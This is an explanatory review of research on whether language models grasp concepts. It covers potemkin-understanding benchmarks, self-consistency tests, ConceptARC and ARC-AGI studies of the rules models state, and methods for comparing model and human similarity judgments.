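The main difficulty with the framework is knowing what belongs in F_h. If even one person thought the middle line could have any number of syllables up to seven, the 5-8-5 poem would no longer be a keystone. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set of questions is sufficient. Exams for people have the same problem, although teachers have long experience of the mistakes students make.

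### Measuring potemkins

To look for potemkins in real models, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and graded 94.2 percent of the definitions as correct. They used a correct definition as the keystone, then gave the models three kinds of task.

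In the classification task, a model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had psychologists decide which biases each writer showed. In the generation task, the model wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed something into an example or a non-example, for instance by filling in a missing line of a haiku.

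GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete one whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether "soft" rhymes with "out", it said no. It also correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but when given sides of 7 and 2, it failed to name a possible length for the third side, which could be any number between 5 and 9.

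Mancoridis and colleagues define the potemkin rate as the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. A model that guessed on the yes-or-no classification questions would get half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled that task's error rate to give guessing a score of 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
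| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The LessWrong post objects that doubling the rates makes them look bigger, and it includes a table with all of them halved. Halving is correct for classification, but the researchers had not doubled the rates for the other two tasks, generating and editing. Models failed at those tasks 40 percent of the time.

### Whether people would do better

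Mancoridis and colleagues say the combination of right and wrong answers in the ABAB example cannot be reconciled with any answer a person would give, but they did not test this by giving people the same tasks. They offer only a qualitative judgment that the tasks are not too hard for people, and selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The LessWrong poster also wanted a human comparison, though they doubted that people's rates would reach 20 or 30 percent.

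Comparing the models with human experts could make their results on the psychological biases look much less poor. Three psychologists judged whether each Reddit writer showed a bias, and the majority's answer was treated as correct. If, for illustration, each psychologist were right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. A fourth, equally accurate psychologist would disagree with the majority about 26 percent of the time, for a potemkin rate of 0.52. The models' rates on these posts were higher, from 0.62 to 0.82.

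The seven models did much better when they wrote examples of the biases themselves. They failed about 16 percent of the time on average, even though each example had to show two biases and avoid a third. A model that lacked the concept of the sunk cost fallacy would be unlikely to write convincing cases of it, so the models' failures on the Reddit posts more likely came from ambiguity in the posts.

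The pattern is reversed in game theory, where the average failure rate for generation was about 71 percent. But those tasks required a lot of calculation. One was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Another was to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy uses an action with a given probability. The prompt might also require every number in the table to be different. Many economics students could explain both ideas and still get the table wrong on a first attempt.

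People often know what something is without being able to do it. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of famous investors, draws on the psychologist John Anderson's distinction between declarative knowledge, which consists of facts, and procedural knowledge, which guides action. In his theory, people turn the first into the second through practice. *Think with Skills* (2026) gives the example of medical students, who memorize medical facts but need clinical practice to apply them to patients. The gap appears even in simple sorting tasks like Allen and Brooks's, where people often failed to apply a rule they had learned.

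A correct definition is not a keystone if a person can memorize it without being able to use it. A model that can state such a definition but not use it has misunderstood the concept as people sometimes do, so its mistakes are not potemkins in the strict sense. This objection is strong for terms that a student might know only from a list, such as accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants). It is weak for rhyme, because an adult who can explain what an ABAB poem is has heard rhymes since early childhood.

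Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly, then measured how often a model that passed answered all of ten further questions correctly. The share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They call the improvement modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If errors were independent, a model with 85 percent accuracy would meet it about 20 percent of the time, and one with 91 percent accuracy about 39 percent. The results are therefore consistent with models that usually apply the concept correctly but make too many errors to be reliable.

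### Slips in carrying out a task

A model may also have the right concept but fail to carry out what it requires, which is again the difference between competence and performance. The framework does not distinguish such slips from misunderstandings, because it requires f to match f* everywhere. Under the framework, a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line has the wrong interpretation of a haiku.

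GPT-4o's answer about "soft" and "out" fits this explanation well. When asked, the model answered that the words did not rhyme, so it apparently had a usable concept of rhyme but failed to apply it while writing. A person would probably have reread the line and fixed it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that such failures are general. It compares models to patients who can describe an action but cannot perform it, and suggests that explaining a procedure and executing it depend on separate pathways inside a model. One example is Claude Sonnet 4, which insisted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

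If slips were the whole explanation, models trained to work through a problem before answering should make far fewer mistakes, because they can check their work. DeepSeek-R1 is trained this way, while the similar DeepSeek-V3 answers directly. R1 did somewhat better at classifying, with a potemkin rate of 0.47 compared with V3's 0.57, but no better at generating (0.39 against 0.38) and worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36). Working through problems first evidently wasn't enough to prevent R1's mistakes, although this is a single pair of models, and each generation rate depends on about 30 answers.

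The gap between explaining a concept and applying it still matters to users even if it comes entirely from slips. When a person explains a concept well, we expect them to apply it competently. A user who expects the same of a model will be disappointed if it explains the concept well but applies it badly.

### Producing examples and judging them

A model could also answer wrongly because its concept is consistent but differs from people's, or because it has several conflicting versions of the concept. Someone who firmly believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write poems that way and accept them as haikus. To test whether models were consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. Each model then judged, in a separate query, whether each item it had written was an example of the concept.

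The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the judgment contradicts the original request, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than guessing. The average was 0.22, or contradictions in 11 percent of cases. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest, 0.02 or 0.03 depending on the version of the paper. Scores varied even more within a single subject. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

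The two other models that reason before answering, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.16 and 0.04. Checking its work first probably helps a model produce the intended output. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't reason first, scored 0.09, so the advantage isn't consistent.

A model can favour different answers when writing and when judging without contradicting itself. A model asked to name a bird should be more likely to say "robin" than "penguin", but it should judge that both are birds. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for this by correcting for how common each answer is before comparing the model's writing and judging scores. Training on the corrected comparison raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, so training can remove some of the inconsistency.

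Skill at producing answers doesn't guarantee skill at judging them, or the reverse. In *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unanswered questions, o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging answers, though Gemini was better at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models could verify facts better than they could produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts.

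Mancoridis and colleagues also used self-judgment to estimate potemkins without human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from the MMLU exam, it had to write five more on the same concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to write subtly wrong answers and grade those, to check that it didn't approve everything. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote one about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later graded that answer as wrong.

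The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31 percent of the time. Doubling that figure gives a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, reasoning that each disagreement must involve a mistake by the model, either in answering or in grading, while some mistakes go unnoticed because the model approves a wrong answer.

That is a lower bound on how often the model makes a mistake in either answering or grading, not on how often it misunderstands a question. If a model made mistakes in 19 percent of its answers and 19 percent of its grades, independently, the two would conflict about 31 percent of the time. Some of those mistakes could be arithmetic errors unrelated to the concept. The prompt also told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, which could lead it to reject good answers over small flaws.

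The two self-judgment tests also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent, but they were among the three best models on the automatic test, with rates of 0.46 and 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the nearly coherent o3-mini. The LessWrong post reports that reasoning models did well on one test and not the other, which its author could not explain. At least one of the tests must measure something besides a model's grasp of concepts, such as how hard the model's own questions are or how strictly it grades.

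### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2025 benchmark, so its rates describe a past generation. The closest later test is in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which examined how consistently ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, apply concepts. Its 491 concepts come from exam questions and professional tasks, so it doesn't repeat the definition-and-use benchmark, but two of its 12 tests closely resemble the incoherence test.

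Mancoridis and Hitzig correct each score for chance. If C is the share of cases in which a model agrees with itself and p is the share expected from guessing, the corrected score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. On the 2025 test's scale, where lower is better, these scores correspond to 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as the earlier overall score.

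Models may have improved despite this match, since the two studies used different concepts, different prompts and mostly different models. GPT-4o, the most incoherent model in 2025, reached nearly perfect agreement on several of the new tests, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. The newer study asked whether a text was "an invalid example" of a concept, an awkward question that a model could easily misread. It also made "yes" the consistent answer in both tests, so a model that said yes to everything would have looked perfectly consistent. In the 2025 test, half of the consistent answers were "no", so the same habit would have shown up as inconsistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

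Some other weaknesses were larger. In one test, models had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. Their average score was −0.08, about what guessing would produce. In another, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. It may have chosen the wrong option, or its rewrite may have left one of the original answers correct.

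Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after controlling for medical exam scores. The relationship held only between models; within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. The study covered so few models that some other difference between them could explain the relationship. But a model can be consistent and still unsafe, because it can reliably apply the wrong rule, as a person might who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

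Other recent tests suggest that the problem extends to definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions instead of writing them. They were better at rejecting wrong definitions than at accepting right ones, and even the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, failed on at least a quarter of the terms. GPT-5.2 usually reasoned accurately but required definitions to include more than they needed to. In these cases, it knew the facts about the term but disagreed with people about how complete a definition should be.

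A model given a definition may not use it. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested models that label text as toxic or hateful by giving them mismatched definitions. The models' labels shifted with the breadth of the definition but stayed fairly stable overall, and the models remained just as confident. This suggests that they were still relying partly on concepts learned in training.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested whether models could state a strategic principle for a simulated market and then act on it. GPT-4.1-mini acted correctly once in 135 attempts across five conditions. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it stated the principle correctly and acted correctly at the same rate, 25.9 percent, and the paper concludes that the gap between stating and acting had closed. But its figures also appear to show that the model stated the principle correctly and then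 acted wrongly in 14.8 percent of cases, offset by an equal share in which it acted correctly after failing to state the principle. Equal overall rates can therefore hide the mismatch that researchers are looking for.

All these tests specify which concept to apply, whereas someone at work usually has to notice that a concept is relevant. *KWBench* (2026) tests this by giving models professional tasks that contain a hidden conflict of interests, without mentioning game theory. The best model failed 72 percent of the tasks. Models often produced polished analysis that answered the wrong question, which received no credit. A model could define a zero-sum game and answer every classification question about it correctly, yet fail to recognize that it was in one when the task didn't say so.

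## Right answers reached through other concepts

Some grid puzzles test whether a solver can find the relevant concept when nobody has named it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created 1,000 of them in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only what people know from birth or learn very early, such as that the world contains objects, that one group can be larger than another, and that one shape can contain another.

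Solving one counting puzzle doesn't show that the solver can count, because it may have found the answer another way. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore built a set of easier puzzles around 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. Eight of the concepts are relations or properties: above and below, center, filled and not filled, horizontal and vertical, inside and outside, same and different, top and bottom in two dimensions, and top and bottom in three dimensions. The other eight are operations: clean up, complete a shape, copy, count, extend to a boundary, extract objects, move to a boundary, and put in order.

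The puzzles for a concept look quite different from one another. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, a gray line divides the grid into two halves, and the answer contains both halves if they are identical and only the left one if they are not. Moskvichev and colleagues argued that a solver who succeeds on such varied puzzles very likely has the concept. People given three tries averaged 83 to 97 percent, depending on the concept, while GPT-4 scored 3 to 33 percent. Later models did well enough to test that argument.

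### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to state its rule in words as well as produce the finished grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. The researchers compared the models' responses with unpublished answers and explanations from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

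They then sorted the rules by hand. A correct-intended rule expresses the general concept that the puzzle's designers meant the solver to find. A correct-unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. One puzzle, in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects from a grid, produced all three kinds.

| Solver | Rule, shortened | Classification |
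|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by color code, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule treats the digits as quantities, although they are arbitrary labels for colors. Such a rule can still fit some examples. Suppose four shapes of equal size are, from top to bottom, blue (1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). Gemini's rule removes the two shapes with the lowest codes, which here are the top and bottom shapes, so it gives the same result as the intended rule. If the top shape is orange (7) instead, Gemini's rule removes the red and green shapes and leaves the top one in place. In the actual puzzle, Gemini's rule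 worked on every example but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

On the test grids, o3 scored slightly higher than people, solving 77.1 percent compared with 73 percent for people on their first try. Gemini solved 66.0 percent and Claude 60.2 percent, though Claude's score rises to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong format are counted. To compare rules, Beger and colleagues mostly used a second set of runs, in which the models could also write and run Python programs. The table shows which kinds of rule accompanied the correct answers in those runs.

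| Solver | Test grids solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. In the run without Python, where o3 scored 77.1 percent, the share was about 32 percent. People and o3 were almost equally likely to give an incorrect rule, so nearly all of the difference comes from rules that worked but that the designers had not intended.

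These rules often failed on the test grid. Based on the published percentages, o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 grids and solved about 264 of those, or 96 percent. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 grids and solved about 76, or 55 percent. People who didn't know the designers' rules gave the same answer as the designers 73 percent of the time on a first try, so those rules are mostly the ones that people find natural. This weakens the objection that other rules fail only because the designers decide what counts as right.

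A model might not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90 percent of cases the grid it produced matched that rule. The match is most convincing when the answer is wrong, because a model that states an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake the rule predicts was probably following that rule or an equivalent one.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

When the models received pictures instead of digits, their scores fell sharply. Without Python, o3 solved 5.6 percent of the grids. With Python, which let it analyze the images with computer vision software, it solved 29.2 percent but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent. Gemini solved 5.8 percent and stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent, while Claude solved 6.9 percent and stated it for 14.4 percent.

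Much of what looks like potemkin understanding here came from misreading the images. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colors, and even o3 made some visual error in about half the puzzles. The image scores therefore understated how often the models had found the right concept, while the text scores overstated it.

### How fair the comparison with people is

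The human figures are incomplete. For nearly 19 percent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and the 2023 study did not collect rules for wrong answers. Excluding the unclassified answers raises people's share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7 to about 9 percent. If all the missing or unclear rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 percent, about the same as for o3 and Gemini and higher than for Claude. That is very unlikely, because people often solve a puzzle as intended and then explain it badly, but only better data could rule out a gap between people and the models that is smaller than the reported one.

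A more serious problem is that people saw pictures, while the models were given digits. A person given rows of digits might also notice that the numbers go up. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier researchers had taken high scores on the same digits as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would do with digits. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from the models' concepts and how much from the format of the input. The same doubt applies to a count of the words in the rules. People more often wrote "object" or "shape", and models more often wrote "cell", "row" or "value", which are natural words for someone reading a table of numbers.

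When o3 worked from images with the help of Python, 30 percent of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This is limited evidence that the digits aren't the whole explanation, since o3 may have used Python to convert the images back into numbers.

A later model, GPT-5.2, also seems to have relied on the digits. When Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a symbol such as "!" or "?", the model's score fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in another. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so a solver that used only objects and positions should have done equally well. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to the usual digits during training on ARC puzzles.

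The models also did not have one fixed rule for each puzzle. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule was classified the same way in all three runs only about 55 percent of the time. Across its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86 percent of the 480 grids. So o3 could usually find the concept people find, but it didn't reliably use that concept over others that fitted the examples. This failing may be easier to correct than lacking the concept.

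Sorting the rules also required judgment. Four people independently classified 192 of them and agreed with one another 84.8 percent of the time on average. This is good agreement, but the classification of individual rules can still be disputed.

### Ten test grids for every puzzle

Reading thousands of rules is slow, but a researcher can also expose an unintended rule by giving the model more grids to solve, since a rule that works by coincidence should eventually fail. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The program combines a layout (say, a yellow box with red squares around and inside it), a selector that picks out some of the objects (those inside the box) and an action (turn them green). They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them all by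 hand.

The tests covered only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.2 percent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.2 percent, so for 70 percent of the puzzles it solved some but not all. It did best on puzzles about the center of a grid (83.3 percent) and worst on those about counting (33.3 percent), sameness (36.3 percent) and order (40.3 percent), which often require comparing several objects.

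Partial success could come from a model that uses unintended rules or from one that finds the right rule but makes mistakes applying it. A model that gets an average of one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not classify stated rules, so their scores can't separate the two explanations. Without human scores on the new puzzles, it is also hard to know how demanding the ten-grid standard is.

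In another experiment, they trained a small model called VARC from scratch on only these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3 percent, more than any of the large language models had managed with three. Extra examples rule out more mistaken rules. People seem to need few examples in ARC because they already favor the kinds of rules that designers have in mind.

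### Grouping puzzles by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's vector right after the third example and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then measured how often a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50 percent of the time.

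At the layer where the grouping was clearest, puzzles with the same action were closer 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for puzzles with the same concept. Puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar layouts, colors and numbers of changed squares. The score for actions fell only to 71.6 percent. VARC showed the same pattern more strongly, with 86.2 percent for actions and 70.8 percent for concepts.

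The model therefore tends to place a puzzle about recoloring things inside a box nearer to other recoloring puzzles than to a puzzle about removing things from inside a box. It may still have a concept of "inside". The score for concepts was well above 50 percent, and among VARC's puzzles about expanding the edges of objects, those with objects inside a region formed a separate group from those with objects outside one. A measure of overall distance can also miss a concept that affects only a small part of a vector. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's internal activations, might detect it.

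It isn't clear that people would group the puzzles differently. Recoloring and removing are human concepts too, and nobody asked people to arrange the puzzles by similarity. An independent annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75 percent of the puzzles, but chose from the list of 16 concepts. The researchers also note that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use these groupings when they solve a puzzle.

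### Where the strongest models stand

The leading companies' models have since solved nearly all the ARC puzzles. The tests now come in three versions. The table gives November 2026 scores from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
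| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles of the original kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1 percent. The recent scores come from a setup that preserves a model's private reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the foundation's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent and GPT-6.2 scores 70.3 percent.

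These scores limit how often the newest models can be using unintended rules as fragile as o3's. When o3 used an unintended rule, it produced the wrong grid about 45 percent of the time. At that failure rate, a model that fails on only 1.5 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles could be using such rules on only about 3 percent of them, or somewhat more if it gets a second try at each puzzle. The newest models might still use unintended rules that fail less often, and these would be hard to detect because an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually has a single test grid.

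A player who acts on a mistaken rule in an ARC-AGI-3 game will see something unexpected happen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September version of the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The model clearly finds rules that work in unfamiliar settings. Its notes are a dense shorthand that refers to moving parts by color number and to controls by their coordinates, which is not how most people would describe a game. This shorthand doesn't show that the model lacks human concepts, since chess players also record moves as coordinates and still have a concept of a knight. Someone would have to analyze the rules in the notes, as Beger and colleagues did for the 2025 models, to find out whether they express the concepts that people use.

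### When a different rule is good enough

Some of the rules that Beger and colleagues classified as unintended are quite reasonable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed magenta squares to black if they touched a black area that extended to the edge of the grid. The researchers describe this as a substitute for the concept of containment. Yet being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is close to what "outside" means, and a mathematician might define it that way. Calling the rule a failure because a person would have put it differently would be the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against. The two concepts can give different answers in unusual cases. If a box runs off the edge of the grid, a person may still see it as having an inside, but Gemini's rule would treat that space as outside.

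In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This tends to work because the shapes on top hide parts of the one at the bottom. The rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all three test grids, so its flaw could not have been found from scores on that puzzle. It would fail if a thin, hollow frame were on top of the pile, because the frame would fill very little of its own rectangle.

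These two rules differ in how soon they depart from the human concept when the cases change. A researcher can test this by changing features the rule might rely on by accident, for example by recoloring or resizing the shapes or adding a hollow one. If the answers still match people's across all such changes, the remaining difference between the rule and the human concept has little effect on what the system does.

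Reaching a right answer through other concepts may still affect how well people can work with the system. Someone who reads that Gemini sorted the shapes by color code can spot the misunderstanding and correct it, but someone who receives only the finished grid can't, and will probably assume that Gemini identified the top and bottom objects as they did.

In some work, an unfamiliar rule is an advantage. Beger and colleagues mention the search for new patterns in protein sequences, where an experiment can test a prediction and the system does not need to have reached it in a human way. But when someone teaches by example, the learner has to find the rule the teacher meant. Suppose a warehouse manager shows a robot three stacks of boxes and takes the top and bottom box from each. Many rules fit these choices, and no experiment on the boxes would reveal which one the manager meant. A robot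 that has learned to take the two lightest boxes has misunderstood, even if it has picked the right boxes from every stack so far.

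## How concepts relate to one another and to experience

Someone who has the concept of a dog knows that a dog is more like a wolf than like a car. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, relations like these make up most of a concept's meaning, so tests of one concept at a time miss much of what people and models might share. Researchers have therefore compared whole systems of concepts, partly to find out what difference experience makes. Philosophers disagree about whether words need a connection to the world to refer to anything, but researchers can measure whether a model that has only processed text about flowers organizes its concepts the way people who have smelled flowers do.

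### Comparing two sets of similarities

To measure representational alignment, a researcher needs similarity scores from people, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, and from the model. The model's scores can be its own ratings or the distances between its vectors. Representational similarity analysis then compares the two sets of scores in four steps:

1. Make one table for people and one for the model, with a similarity score for every pair of items.
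2. Keep each pair once, and leave out each item's similarity to itself.
3. Within each table, rank the pairs from most to least similar.
4. Calculate how well the two rankings match.

The usual measure of the match is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no pairs tie.

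Suppose the items are a dog, a wolf, a cat and a car, which make six pairs. The ranks below are invented.

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog and cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and wolf | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wolf and car | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. That would be a good result for this field, yet the model puts a dog nearer to a car than to a wolf. Text could produce this mistake, because people often write about dogs and cars together, and things can be closely associated without being similar.

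A model that distinguished only animals from cars would score even higher. It would treat the three pairs of animals as equally similar and the three pairs with a car as equally dissimilar. Its correlation with people's judgments would be 0.88, using the version of the formula that allows for ties. Much of a high score can therefore come from broad distinctions that are easy to get right.

### Choosing the odd one out

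People use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. The odd-one-out task avoids scales. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The third object also provides context for judging how similar the other two are. People would pair a dog with a wolf if the third object is a car, but they might pair the dog with a cat if the three objects are a dog, a wolf and a cat, because dogs and cats are both pets.

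The largest collection of human answers covers 1,854 objects from a database called THINGS, including almonds, banjos and satellites. These objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets. The 12,340 people who took part judged 4.7 million, less than half a percent, so researchers estimate the rest by giving each object a vector that predicts people's choices. The probability that people pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

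P(i, j) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

The vector x_i gives object i's value on each of several dimensions. To get x_i · x_j, one multiplies the two objects' values on each dimension and adds the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "part of town life", and that a dog has the values (2, 1), a wolf (2, 0) and a car (0, 1). Then x_i · x_j is 4 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car. The formula predicts that people will pick the car as the odd one out about 94 percent of the time, the wolf 5 percent and the dog 2 percent.

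The fitting procedure allows no negative values and sets most values near zero, so each object is described by a few dimensions that people can usually name. People often disagree about the odd one out, so even the best possible predictor would match an individual's choice only about 67 percent of the time.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triplets to two models that are now several generations old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as people had. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received each object's name and a short description. The researchers then fitted 66-dimensional vectors to each model's choices, to match the number of dimensions an earlier study had found in people's choices.

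All three sets of vectors had dimensions for animals, food, transport and electronics. Forty-two of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's correlated with a human dimension above 0.4. Du and colleagues call these strong correlations, but two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance.

The evidence from broad categories is stronger. The researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average vector. This put 87.1 percent of the objects in the right category when the vectors came from people's choices, 83.4 percent when they came from ChatGPT's and 78.3 percent when they came from Gemini's. Chance was about 10 percent.

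Unlike people, neither model had a separate dimension for red or black. ChatGPT's choices instead separated kinds of things more finely, such as wild animals from livestock and frozen treats from hot drinks. ChatGPT may have lacked color dimensions partly because it received descriptions of the objects, which often omit color. But Gemini received photographs, which show color, and it lacked those dimensions too.

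Du and colleagues also report how well each set of vectors reproduced the similarity judgments of the model or people it came from, with correlations of 0.71 for ChatGPT, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. These correlations do not measure agreement between models and people.

### Concepts from descriptions alone

ChatGPT-3.5 was trained on text and then on human feedback. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how much a model can learn from predicting text alone, so they used models without the feedback training.

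Their method works like a dictionary in reverse. The prompt contains a few descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model should continue with "moon". The researchers treat the vector the model uses to predict this word as the model's representation of the concept. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

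Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, produced exactly the right word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24. To test whether the model was just copying, the researchers sometimes gave it the description they were about to ask about, paired with a meaningless string of letters. With no other examples, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

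The similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for word pairs in SimLex-999, a standard test. For FastText, an older method similar to Word2Vec, the correlation was 0.46. The vectors also predicted 52.4 percent of people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, a little over halfway between the 33.3 percent expected from guessing and the highest score possible given how much people disagree with one another.

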